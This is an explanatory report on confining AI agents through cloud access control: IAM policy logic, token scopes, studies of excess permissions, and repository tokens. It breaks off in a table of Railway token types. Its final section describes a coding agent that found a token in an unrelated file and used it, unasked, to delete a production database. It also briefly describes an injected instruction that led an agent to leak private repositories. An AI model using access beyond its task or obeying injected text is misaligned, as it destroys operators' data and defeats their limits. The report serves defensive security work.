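# Containing AI agents with third-party access control that may be misconfigured

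## What does it mean to contain an agent with someone else's access control?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools and services as well as writing text. It may read a company's files, query a database or start a server. Containment means keeping the agent's possible actions within limits its operator chose, whatever the agent tries. An operator can build some of those limits alone, for example by running the agent on a machine with no network connection. But an agent that works in cloud and software services acts on a vendor's machines, where the limits are mostly settings in the vendor's access control: permission policies, access tokens, default options and isolated test environments. The operator chooses the settings, and the vendor's software enforces them. During 2026, several AI agents reached systems their operators had meant to keep them out of, so the reliability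 of this arrangement is now a practical question.

The intended boundary is what the operator believes the agent can do. The effective boundary is what the agent can actually do, given every policy, token, default and vendor flaw. Containment has failed wherever the effective boundary is wider than the intended one, even if the agent never uses the extra access.

Written instructions to the model do not change the effective boundary on what the agent can do. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four open-source agents that keep their rules of conduct, usually including some security guidance, in text files for the model to read. These files influence the model's output but enforce nothing, and text the model reads later can override them. They suggest treating the model the way an operating system treats a user, as an untrusted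 party that may request anything but gets only what a separate program permits. When an agent works in a cloud service, the vendor controls the program that makes the final check.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a company wants an agent to summarise its sales reports. The reports are in a folder called `reports`, inside a cloud store called `company-files` that also holds folders for payroll and contracts. The agent needs the file for May.

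The model requests an action by writing a structured text call that names a tool ("read file") and its arguments (the file's path). The agent's runtime, an ordinary program wrapped around the model, parses that text, runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and calls the model again. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that permission should be decided for each call as the model makes it, because no one granting broad permission at the start of a task can anticipate what the model will request later.

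Next the tool attaches a credential, usually a token. A token is a piece of data that gives access to whoever presents it, within its scope (the set of actions it allows) and its lifetime. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the web standard for such "bearer" tokens, puts no further condition on the holder, so the receiving service cannot tell from the token alone whether the agent, a colleague's script or a thief is presenting it. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a newer standard for connecting agents to tools, limits this access a little. Under the protocol, a tool server should list the scopes a request needs, so that the agent's software can request only those. The server must also reject any token not issued for it.

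The vendor's service then authenticates the caller, which means only that it works out which identity is calling. An identity is a person, program or agent that the access control system can recognise and grant permissions to. Operators often give an agent a role, an identity that a program can take on temporarily and that comes with temporary credentials. Some services skip authentication for some requests. *Policy evaluation logic*, from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), mentions that the AWS storage service, S3, accepts certain requests from anonymous callers.

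Authorization comes next. The cloud service's identity and access management (IAM) system decides which identity may do what to which resource. It uses policies, which are written rules that allow or deny named actions on named resources, sometimes under conditions. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al.) describes how the AWS engine does this. Each policy statement has five parts: an effect (allow or deny), a principal (the identity), an action, a resource and an optional condition. A request has four: a principal, an action, a resource and context, such as the time or the caller's network address. The engine first checks for a matching statement that denies the request. If there is one, the result is an explicit deny, even if other statements allow the request. Otherwise, the engine allows the request if a matching statement allows it, and returns an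 implicit deny if no statement matches.

That rule is simple, but several kinds of policy feed into it. Some attach to the identity and some to the resource. A permissions boundary puts a ceiling on what an identity's own policies can grant, a session policy narrows a role for one period of use, and organisation-wide policies cap everyone in an account. From the order of checks that AWS (2025) documents, one can write down what an agent working in a role may do within a single account, leaving aside a few exceptions:

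permitted = (O ∩ (R ∪ (I ∩ B ∩ S))) minus D

Here O is what the organisation-wide policies allow, I is what the role's own policies allow, B is the permissions boundary, S is the session policy, R is whatever a policy on the resource grants directly to the agent's session, and D is everything that any policy explicitly denies. Because R is added by union outside the brackets that hold B and S, another team can widen the agent's access by editing a policy on its own storage, and neither the permissions boundary nor the session policy will limit that grant. An operator who needs a limit to hold is better off writing an explicit deny than relying on the absence of an allow.

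Finally, the service acts or refuses, and its answer goes back into the agent's list of messages. If the answer is a refusal, the model may try something else.

| Step | Who sets it | Who runs it | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The operator picks the tools, the model picks the call | Operator | Operator |
| Credential | The operator asks for a scope, the issuer grants it | The operator's tool stores and presents it | Operator, for the scope granted |
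| Identification | The operator creates identities and roles | Vendor | Vendor; the operator sees logged results |
| Policy evaluation | The operator writes policies, the vendor supplies defaults and the rules of evaluation | Vendor | The operator can read the policies; the vendor and its auditors can examine the engine |
| Action or refusal | The vendor designs the service | Vendor | Vendor; the operator sees the outcome |

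### Who answers for what

Cloud companies describe this split as shared responsibility. AWS's *Shared responsibility* makes the vendor responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the hardware, networks and software that run its services, and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. The customer's share depends on the product. A customer who rents a virtual machine has to patch its operating system and set its firewall. With a storage service, AWS runs the underlying systems, so the customer only has to manage and classify the data and set the right permissions. So when an agent works through services like this, permissions are most of what its operator controls.

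The same split between vendor and customer applies to checking the access control. Customers can assess it by reading the vendor's control and compliance documents. For IAM itself, AWS points to third-party auditors who regularly test its side. This gives customers some evidence that competent people have examined the system, but customers have not examined it themselves.

### What a good boundary requires

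*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles that are still standards for judging such a system. The rest of this report relies on two of them. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions that the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and narrows down where an investigator has to look afterwards. Fail-safe defaults means that no one has access until there is a positive reason to grant it.

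Their argument for fail-safe defaults rests on which mistakes people notice. When a permission system wrongly refuses a legitimate request, a user quickly complains, but when it would wrongly allow an illegitimate one, the error goes unnoticed because normal work doesn't involve making such requests. The implicit deny in the AWS engine follows this principle, though AWS exempts the root user, the account's original owner identity, which has full access from the start. Even with deny by default, a customer who writes too broad a policy may never find out.

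Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why it is hard to determine the effective boundary from an access list. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever reach file X, a reviewer has to check whether O'Hara has access to X, then whether O'Hara may change who has access to X, then whether O'Hara may change who may change it. An agent with permission to edit policies therefore has a much wider effective boundary than its current policies suggest. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege is not enough for agents at all. One agent may write a file that a second agent acts on, so a review that checks permissions one at a time can find each one harmless and miss that together they allow something no reviewer approved. Parisel proposes a model for screening such combinations at design time, which flags possible exposure but does not show that any agent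 has used it.

The mechanism that checks access must itself meet three requirements. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study addressed the threat of a legitimate user who writes programs to get round the controls, and an agent's position is closer to that user's than to an outside intruder's. It proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what is authorised. The monitor must be tamper-proof, it must always be invoked, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two requirements.

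A large cloud vendor can make a respectable case that it meets all three requirements. The agent cannot reach the engine's code, although an agent allowed to edit policies can undermine the engine's decisions. On the second requirement, AWS states that every request to its cloud passes through its authorization engine, more than 1.2 billion a second. Progress since 1972 is most striking on the third. Anderson complained of an operating system with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to certify. Chakarov and colleagues spent four years rebuilding the AWS engine as about 2,750 lines of code in a language designed for proof, and proved that this code matches a formal specification. They also proved 52 properties of the specification, including that a deny always overrides an allow.

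Running the new engine beside the old one on live traffic still revealed seven mismatches, each caused by a gap or an error in the specification. The specification was corrected until the two engines agreed on 10<sup>15</sup> samples. Because the aim was to match the old engine, any of its quirks that broke none of the proved properties could have survived. The proof also covers only the engine's answers. It does not show that each of the more than 200 services using the engine requests a decision about the right resource and then enforces it.

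The vendor does all this verification itself. Customers can read the paper, but they can seldom examine the code in production or repeat the proof, so they can seldom check the third requirement. Anderson found a similar problem when manufacturers maintain their own software, because the buyer has no way to certify that nobody has added a backdoor. Cedar, a separate AWS policy engine, is a partial exception. AWS publishes Cedar's code and, according to the Lean project, which develops the proof language of that name, checks it against a formal model on millions of random inputs. Customers who run Cedar in-house can inspect the code they run, but customers of a hosted service still have to trust that the vendor runs the code it published. Regulation does not insist on this kind of verification either. The US government's catalogue of security controls keeps Anderson's three requirements almost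 word for word, but CSF Tools' *AC-25* entry shows that control in none of the low, moderate or high baselines.

A perfect reference monitor can still approve the wrong action if a request arrives under the wrong authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had no right to access that file gave its name to the compiler as the destination for some optional output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. The operating system had correctly determined that the compiler was allowed to write there. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own permissions and the user's, and had no way to indicate which one it was using.

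Agents routinely recreate this arrangement. Surapani and colleagues observe that a request may involve four separate parties: the user who wants something done, the model that picks the action, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. A tool with its own broad credentials will use them for anyone who manages to direct it, which can include the author of a document the agent reads.

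### One folder, four ways to fail

The agent that summarises sales reports only needs permission to read files in one folder. Suppose the developer's first policy causes an access-denied error, and the developer, in a hurry, adds wildcards (`*`) until the error goes away.

| | Effect | Action | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent needs | Allow | `read` | `company-files/reports/*` |
| What the developer wrote | Allow | `*` | `company-files/*` |

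An asterisk is a wildcard that matches any run of characters, including none. The matching rule published by Chakarov and colleagues has no special case for the slash between folders, so an asterisk after `company-files/` matches every folder and everything inside them. The asterisk in the action column covers writing and deleting. If the agent now asks to overwrite `company-files/payroll/june.csv`, the engine finds an allow rule and no deny rule, so it allows the request, exactly as documented. Nobody has any reason to check, because the sales summaries still arrive on time.

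The surplus here is excess permission, which an identity holds but does not need for its work. The asterisks are a misconfiguration, meaning a setting under the customer's control that makes the effective boundary wider than the intended one. The customer can find this fault by reading its own policy and fix it by editing a line.

Even if the policy is right and the agent's role may only read reports, the agent can still overwrite the payroll file if the token it uses has too broad a scope. For example, the tool might present a token that an administrator once made for a backup job, which allows reading and writing across the whole store. The service then identifies the caller as the backup job and evaluates the backup job's policies instead of the agent's. Someone who reviews only the agent's policy will miss the problem.

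A provider's default, the setting a service applies when the customer chooses nothing, can do the same damage. Suppose the agent shares a role with other programs, some of which do write to payroll, and the operator plans to narrow the role with a session policy each time the agent starts. If the operator's script omits that policy, AWS still starts the session, using a default session policy that narrows nothing, and the agent gets all of the role's permissions. The customer has no faulty line to find because the error is a missing policy.

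Even if the policy, token and defaults are all correct, the vendor's service may still overwrite the payroll file, because the engine evaluates the request incorrectly or the storage service never consults the engine. This is an enforcement flaw, an error in the vendor's code or operations that grants access the settings forbid. The customer cannot find it by reading the settings, because the settings are correct. The customer can attempt the forbidden write, but a refusal shows only that the service blocked that request. Anderson likewise said that when a "tiger team" tries to break into a computer system to test it and fails, the system's security is unknown.

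## How often do cloud policies allow more than the work needs?

The developer in the last example, who added wildcards until an error went away, made a common mistake. Published figures for how common it is range from 18% to 99%. Most come from security companies, which examine their own customers' cloud accounts and sell products that find excess permissions. The clearest test is a university study that compared what policies allow with what programs do.

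### Policies compared with code

In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) studied 789 open-source applications written for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs, called functions, on servers that AWS manages. They collected the code from GitHub in October 2025 and kept only projects with at least ten stars. Each project also had to include the application's permission policies, so the researchers could see both which permissions the developer had granted and how the functions used them.

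Their tool, PrivLess, needs a list of the permissions that each AWS call requires. No cloud provider publishes a complete list, so the researchers assembled one from six kinds of evidence, including AWS's reference documentation and naming conventions. PrivLess analyzes an application's code without running it, traces the AWS calls that each function can make and looks up the permissions for those calls. It also expands each wildcard in the policy into all the actions it matches. Any permission that the policy grants but the calls do not require is excess.

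PrivLess sometimes counts a permission in a policy as needed even when it finds no matching call. It does so if the function uses the same service, no other function in the application makes that call, and the permission is for a kind of access the function already uses. For example, if a function only reads data, PrivLess does not count an unmatched write permission as needed.

One application in the sample has five functions, which create, list, fetch, update and delete tasks in a single database table. One policy gives all five functions the same six permissions, which makes 30 grants. Each function makes only one kind of call and so needs only one permission, which means 25 of the grants are excess. The function that lists tasks, for instance, can also delete them. A reviewer who compared the policy with the application as a whole would find only one excess permission, because the five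 functions together use the other five.

Across the sample, 376 applications (47.7%) had more permissions than their code needed. The policies granted 538,390 permissions and the code needed 1,896, so 99.65% of the grants were excess. Most of this excess came from wildcards. The 184 applications with a wildcard among their permitted actions had about 98% of all the grants, since a single asterisk can stand for more than a hundred actions. Applications without such wildcards had about 15 permissions on average, and PrivLess classified 62% of those permissions as unnecessary.

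Yeboah-Duako and Datta also looked for privilege escalation, which means using existing permissions to obtain stronger ones, like Saltzer and Schroeder's user who may change the access list. Their headline figure is that 18.8% of applications had this ability without needing it, but the count behind it is 93 of 789 applications, or 11.8%. The code in 19 applications did need the ability. If those 19 are among the 93, then 74 applications, or about 9%, had it needlessly. This estimate is also approximate because the researchers classified permissions by keywords in their names. Twelve applications could switch off logs or alarms, and none needed to.

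PrivLess can overestimate or underestimate excess permissions. It misses calls made through some third-party libraries or directly to AWS over the web, so it may label a needed permission as excess. To check for this, the researchers cut five applications' policies down to what PrivLess recommended and tried to run them. One application failed to deploy. Of the 31 functions they tested in the other four, 29 behaved as before on software that imitates AWS, counting functions that failed under both policies as unchanged. On AWS itself, 21 behaved as before, but nine of the other ten had not deployed there. The researchers traced only one breakage to a call PrivLess had missed.

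Other features of the method suggest that 47.7% is an underestimate. PrivLess counts surplus actions but not surplus resources, so an application that can read every store in the account but needs only one folder can be counted as having no excess. In 354 of the applications, a policy applied to every resource. PrivLess also seems to have undercounted surplus actions. It found no excess in about 75 of the 184 applications with wildcard actions, and it is unlikely that so many programs use every action their wildcards match. The sample may also not represent companies' private systems well, since it consists of public GitHub projects, some of which are templates and demonstrations.

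The comparison works because a function's code fixes which calls it can make, whereas an agent's model chooses the calls while the agent runs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out that an agent's needs change between tasks and even during one, so a fixed set of permissions that covers all its tasks will often exceed what any single task requires. Even a carefully written policy may therefore leave an agent with excess permissions most of the time.

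### What the security companies found

Intruder, a company that sells security scanning, analysed cloud settings at 3,000 organisations over the twelve months to July 2026. Compare the Cloud's *Cloud Security Split* identifies these organisations as Intruder's customers. *2026 Cloud Security Index* (Andrew, 2026) reports that 83% of AWS accounts had at least one policy that allowed privilege escalation. On Google Cloud, 53% of accounts had an overly permissive service account, which is an identity for a program. Andrew's summary names these checks but doesn't give the rule behind them. Every AWS account needs an administrator, whose policy allows privilege escalation by design, so if the check counts such policies, the 83% figure is a poor measure of carelessness.

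The lowest figure is also the one most directly about AI. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 18% of organisations had a role that AWS's AI services can take on and that carries excess permissions Tenable rates as high or critical. Tenable, which sells cloud security software, used anonymised data from April to October 2025, and to December for the AI findings. The rate is probably well above 18% among organisations that use AWS's AI services, because those that don't are unlikely to have such a role. Among AWS users who were customers of Datadog, a monitoring company, 13% used AWS's hosted AI models in September 2025 and 21% a year later. The two companies' customers differ too much to divide one figure by the other, but the organisations with an over-permissioned role could be a large part of those with any AI service to misconfigure.

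Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) reports that 52% of non-human identities, such as those used by programs, held critical excess permissions, against 37% of human ones. Many of the roles that organisations had created for AI were inactive, including 70% of those for agents on Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted AI models. Anyone who can assume an inactive role can still use its permissions.

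Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) covers thousands of the company's customers, with most of the data from September 2026. It gives no figure for overly broad roles, but it does show how many organisations have a second safeguard called a data perimeter, a rule that refuses an otherwise valid request unless it comes from a trusted account or network. Datadog found one at 55% of organisations on AWS, up from 40% in 2025. Most had attached the rule to individual data stores, and only 2.3% had put it in an organisation-wide policy. A data perimeter helps against a thief who uses a stolen token from elsewhere, but it does much less to confine an agent that runs on the company's own network, because the agent's requests already come from a trusted place.

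Older studies produced the most extreme numbers. In 2022, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined more than 680,000 identities in 18,000 cloud accounts at 200 organisations. It found that 99% of the identities had permissions they had not used for at least 60 days. Part of the excess came from policies written by cloud providers, which many customers prefer to writing their own. These policies granted 2.5 times as many permissions as policies written by customers. A provider can also widen its own policies later. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021 AWS mistakenly changed the policy for its support staff to let them read stored files, when they were meant to see only descriptions of the files.

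Three Microsoft reports found that cloud identities use few of the permissions they are granted. The *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, based on assessments at more than 150 organisations, found that over 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. The *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* drew on more than 500 assessments and found that 1% of granted permissions were used. The *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* covered 209 million identities and found that they used 2% of their granted permissions.

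The 1% figure mainly reflects how many all-powerful and inactive identities organisations keep, and is weak evidence of how well people write policies for an ordinary working program. In the 2023 data, more than half of identities were "super admins", which hold every permission on every resource. The major clouds had over 40,000 permissions to grant, so a super admin would have to use more than 400 different ones to reach 1%. More than 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the past 90 days.

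### Why the figures run from 18% to 99%

| Who measured | Share of what | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenable | Organisations | A role open to AWS AI services has high or critical excess permissions | 18% |
| Yeboah-Duako and Datta | Open-source applications | The policy allows actions the code does not need | 47.7% |
| Tenable | Non-human identities | The identity has critical excess permissions | 52% |
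| Andrew | AWS accounts | A policy allows privilege escalation | 83% |
| Unit 42 | Identities | Some permissions have gone unused for 60 days | 99% |
| Microsoft | Granted permissions | An identity has used the permission | 1% |

Much of the spread comes from the unit. An account counts as faulty if it contains one faulty identity, and an organisation counts if any of its accounts does. If each identity has a chance *p* of being faulty, independently of the others, then the chance that a group of *n* identities contains at least one is

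1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Intruder's figure of 83% of accounts is compatible with most identities being fine. Unit 42's sample had about 38 identities per account and 3,400 per organisation. If 1% of identities were faulty, spread at random, 32% of such accounts and practically every organisation would have at least one fault. About 4.6% of identities would have to be faulty for 83% of accounts to have one. The true share would be higher, because real faults cluster when teams copy one another's policies.

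In Intruder's data, most kinds of fault were rarer in larger organisations, but weak IAM controls were more common, affecting 87% of organisations with up to 250 employees and 98% of the largest. Andrew attributes this to the complexity that comes with more people and roles. The arithmetic above may also explain it, because large organisations have more identities and would score worse even if they were as careful with each one as small organisations are.

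People confuse these units when they repeat the numbers. A Tenable marketing manager told Information Security Buzz that 52% of organisations had non-human identities with critical excess permissions. In Tenable's own article, 52% is the share of non-human identities with such permissions, which is a more alarming claim.

The tests for excess permissions also differ. "Unused" is the easiest to measure, because the vendor's logs record which permissions an identity has exercised. But a role that restores backups after a disaster may go years without using a permission it needs. "Unneeded", the test in PrivLess, requires some account of what the work involves. Permissions are "exploitable" if someone holding the identity could use them to gain wider access. A permission to read one payroll file would not count as exploitable, but it could still be the one the operator most wants to withhold.

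An agent may use permissions it doesn't need. Microsoft recommends fitting permissions to past activity, which works tolerably for a program that does the same thing every day. But if the sales agent from the earlier example has once overwritten a payroll file, the log records that permission as used, and a tool that removes only unused permissions would leave it in place. Operators need a written statement of what the agent is for before they can use logs to decide which permissions to remove.

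### From excess permission to breach

If almost every organisation has some excess permissions, we cannot use them to predict which organisations an intruder will damage. Incident records are a better guide, though most classify a breach by how the intruder first got in.

By that measure, misconfiguration causes a minority of incidents, and its share is falling. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) attributes 21% of incidents on its own platform in the second half of 2025 to misconfiguration, down from 29.4% in the first half. Flaws in software that customers ran there accounted for 44.5%, and weak or missing credentials for 27.2%. The report also covers cases that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled across the major clouds and online software services. Attackers got in through misconfiguration in only 7% of those cases, and through identity problems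 such as phishing and stolen credentials in 83%. Most of the 7% involved problems other than broad policies, such as code repositories and web interfaces that exposed credentials.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has the broadest data, covering more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between October 2024 and November 2025, with almost a hundred data contributors. It classifies 8% of breaches as miscellaneous errors, down from 12% in the previous edition and 25% in the one before. Because this category includes every other kind of mistake as well as misconfigurations, such as an employee leaving documents in an aircraft seat pocket, misconfiguration alone probably caused fewer than 8% of breaches.

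Other sources give much higher numbers because they cover a broader question. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) found that identity weaknesses, which can include stolen passwords and tokens, played a material role in almost 90% of Unit 42's investigations. Expert Insights' *90% of Breaches Linked to Preventable Gaps, Unit 42 Finds* attributes 11% of initial access to identity misconfiguration and insider abuse together. In a survey that Tenable published, 31% of respondents listed excessive permissions among the causes of their cloud breaches. That figure is the closest of all to the question here, but it relies on respondents' beliefs about their own incidents.

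None of these datasets measures how much excess permission contributes after an intruder is inside, when it does most of its harm. A count of entry points can leave out much of a weakness's role in breaches. In Verizon's data, credential abuse was the way in for 13% of breaches, but it occurred at some point in 39%, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. The gap may well be similar or larger for excess permission, since it is seldom the way in and often determines what an intruder can do next.

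Yeboah-Duako and Datta trace the 2019 breach at the US bank Capital One to a policy that used a wildcard where it should have named particular data stores. An intruder took control of one component of the bank's systems on AWS and could then act under that component's identity. The access control then worked as documented, and the wildcard let the intruder reach more than 700 data stores, including some with sensitive customer data.

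The wildcard in the policy determined the size of the loss. If the policy had named only the stores that the component needed, the same intruder with the same identity would have reached only those. The policy did not let the intruder in, so an investigator who recorded only how the intruder got in would file the case under whatever flaw exposed the component.

An attack can also spread very quickly. Andrew describes a recent incident in which an attacker went from exposed credentials to administrator privileges in under ten minutes and compromised 19 AWS identities.

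An agent starts with a valid identity and whatever access its policies allow, which is the position the Capital One intruder reached after the first step. The low shares of breaches that begin with misconfiguration therefore offer little reassurance about containment, because they describe how intruders first get in, and an agent already has access. Incident data also cannot provide the probability that an agent will use excess access, since nearly all these cases involve people who set out to steal something.

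How long a fault stays open also matters, and estimates differ. Andrew reports that Intruder's smaller customers fix cloud faults within 7 to 16 days, those with 1,000 to 5,000 employees take up to 35 days, and the largest take around 10. Verizon found that the outside companies organisations rely on took almost eight months to resolve half of their weak passwords and permission misconfigurations. Intruder's customers are likely to be quicker than most because they pay for daily checks that identify what to fix. Verizon's figure may be more realistic for an operator whose agent uses a smaller software company's services.

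### How much the sellers' interest matters

Intruder, Tenable, Datadog, Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft all sell products that find or fix the faults they count. Microsoft's 2023 report ends by recommending Microsoft's own permissions tool. Selling these products gives the companies a reason to choose the test and the unit that yield the most worrying number, though it doesn't mean they invented their data. The incentive also affects their wording. Tenable found that AI services could take on roles with high or critical excess permissions, but its press release makes the stronger claim that these are "administrative permissions that are rarely audited".

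The samples are biased because they come from companies that pay for security scanning, but the direction of the bias is unclear. These companies may be more careful than average, or they may have bought the product because they knew they had a problem.

Google Cloud has the opposite incentive, because a cloud provider benefits when incidents on its platform are caused by somebody else's software. Its report suggests that Google's secure defaults may have pushed attackers towards software flaws. That may be right, but the percentages would also shift if attacks on software flaws had increased without any improvement in settings. A serious flaw in a widely used web framework did emerge in the second half of 2025, and attackers exploited it within days.

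Even so, Microsoft, Unit 42, Tenable and Intruder have used different samples and tests since 2021, and each found excess permission to be widespread. An executive at Vectra, another security company, told Security Boulevard for *Mismanaged IAM Can Lead to Data Breaches* that it had found over-privileged users in nine of ten assessments. These companies all have an incentive to alarm customers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and the university study carries more weight than its size would suggest. Yeboah-Duako and Datta had no such incentive, published their method in detail, and found excess permission in nearly half of the applications with a test that probably undercounts it.

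The figures closest to an agent's situation are theirs, for programs running under a developer-written policy, and Tenable's 52% for non-human identities. The two tests are too different for the match to mean much. But both figures are near one half, so an operator who has not reviewed an agent's role has no good reason to assume that it grants only what the work needs.

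## How do token scopes fail?

A policy attaches to an identity, but an agent usually acts through a token, whose scope can be narrower than the policy behind it. A well-chosen scope can therefore keep an agent within limits even if the developer wrote too broad a policy. An operator can rely on this only if the service offers a narrow scope and the operator chooses it, lets the token expire and keeps the token from spreading.

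### What a scope can express

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without handing over a password. The service shows the user a consent screen with the program's name and the permissions it requests. If the user agrees, the service issues an access token. Railway, which hosts customers' applications and databases, documents a typical token with a short list of scopes and a lifetime of 3,600 seconds. The program may also get a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

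Scopes are good at limiting the kind of action and the place. Railway offers OAuth scopes at viewer, member and admin level, and Railway lets the user pick on the consent screen which workspaces or projects to share. A scope cannot add to the user's own access, so a program that requests admin rights on behalf of a viewer does not get them. Until it expires or someone revokes it, a token therefore permits

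scope ∩ what the user may do

The same rule applies to a personal access token, but the user creates it by hand and pastes it into a file or tool. Build systems, which test and package code whenever a developer changes it, create a token automatically for each run.

Scopes can't specify the purpose of an action, so even a narrow one leaves room for a confused deputy. If a token lets an agent edit a document, the agent can make the edit the user wanted or one suggested by a stranger's text. Scopes also apply to only one request at a time. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported case in which a malicious instruction in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The token allowed both the reading and the publishing, and the harm came from combining them.

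### Labelling issues in one repository

Suppose an operator wants an agent to sort new issues (bug reports and requests) in one code repository by labeling them. GitHub and GitLab, which host repositories, both allow this, but neither has a token scope limited to it.

On GitHub, the quick choice is a "classic" personal access token with the `repo` scope. Parkinson and colleagues report that this token gives an agent connected through GitHub's own tool server about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and that these tools work in every repository the user can access. A newer, fine-grained token can be limited to one repository, with write access only to its issues. GitLab's project access tokens reach only one project and combine a scope with a role. Changing a label requires the `api` scope, which covers the project's entire API, so the role has to limit what the agent can do.

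| | GitHub | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow token for the job | Fine-grained token for one repository, with write access to issues | Project access token with the `api` scope and the Reporter role |
| Other changes it allows | Open, edit, close and reopen issues; assign people; post comments; lock discussions; create, rename and delete labels and milestones | Open, edit, close and reopen issues; assign people; post comments; create and edit labels and milestones |
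| What it can read | Every issue and comment in the repository | Every issue and comment in the project, including confidential issues, and the source code |

Neither token can be limited to new issues, or to adding labels without removing them. The most dangerous extra permission is probably the ability to comment. In a public repository, strangers write the issues that the agent reads, and anyone can read the comments it posts. If the agent can reach private data through another tool, it could leak that data in a comment.

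An operator can get closer to the intended boundary by writing a small program that holds the token and offers the agent one operation, such as adding a label from a fixed list. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends tools built for specific uses like this, and observes that many official MCP servers instead mirror the service's general interface. The program limits the agent only if the agent cannot read the token and call the service directly.

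Sometimes even the narrowest available scope grants far more access than the job needs. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, compared the access that outside build services request from the sites that host customers' code. Travis CI and CircleCI requested read-only access to code on other hosts, but on GitHub they could request only the `repo` scope, which gives full access to all of the user's public and private repositories. The excess came from GitHub's choice of scopes, since the same services requested less access where the host allowed it. GitHub now has a better option for programs. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a GitHub App, an integration with its own identity, can get tokens that last one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.

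### Developers who leave the broad scope in place

The widely repeated statistic that 99.8% of GitHub workflows have too much privilege also comes from Koishybayev and colleagues. A workflow is a file that lists what GitHub's build system should run and when. Each run automatically gets a token for the repository. At the time of the study, that token could write to the repository by default, and developers could narrow its access by adding a `permissions` field to the file.

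The researchers searched an archive of public GitHub activity from 2019 to July 2021 for events created by the build system's bot account, and found 326,410 repositories. Removing copies of other projects and repositories with no workflows left 213,854 repositories, with 447,238 workflow files. Only 900 of those files set the `permissions` field. The researchers counted the rest as over-privileged, reasoning that a build system needs to read and deploy code but should not normally change it.

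The 99.8% figure measures how rarely developers changed a default. The researchers did not check whether each workflow needed write access, the kind of test PrivLess applied to AWS policies. Some workflows certainly did need it, because the sample came from repositories where the bot had visibly acted on GitHub, and many such actions require write access. Of the 900 workflows that set the permissions field, 62% set it to read-only. If the others had similar needs, the share with unneeded write access would be nearer 62% than 99.8%, though developers who set permissions may not be typical.

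A later study suggests that more developers now declare permissions. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of workflows declared none. The study treats all of these as having write access by default, but the true share is lower if some of their repositories default to read-only. Its other results suggest neglect more than recklessness. The most serious of the common faults were missing fields, and clearly dangerous constructions were rare. One of these, inserting secrets directly into commands, appeared in 4.7% of workflows.

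Even a developer who sets the `permissions` field carefully may grant too much, because GitHub applies it to a whole job, which can have many steps. If one step publishes a release and another only checks spelling, both can use the permission to publish. *Granite* (2025) examined 12,915 jobs from 500 workflows in popular repositories and counted a job as over-privileged if any step had a permission that only another step needed. This problem could arise in at least 6,212 of the jobs, or about half, because they had several steps with known permissions.

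Developers have a further reason to choose the broad scope for agents, because the permissions an agent needs change from task to task. Unless some system adjusts permissions for each task, a narrow token causes repeated interruptions that a broad one avoids.

### The database deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies, kept its live production database with Railway. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane recounts that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, apparently to fix the mismatch. The volume held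 the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to have gone too. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and Crane says the project's instructions to the agent included explicit safety rules.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway gave no warning that it could do anything else. He concluded that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that the token was account-scoped, the broadest type. Narrower types existed, he wrote, but the process of creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

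Railway's *Public API* documentation supports part of each account:

| Token | Where it works | Limit on operations |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can access | None listed beyond the user's own permissions |
| Workspace | One workspace | None listed |
| Project | One environment in one project | None listed |

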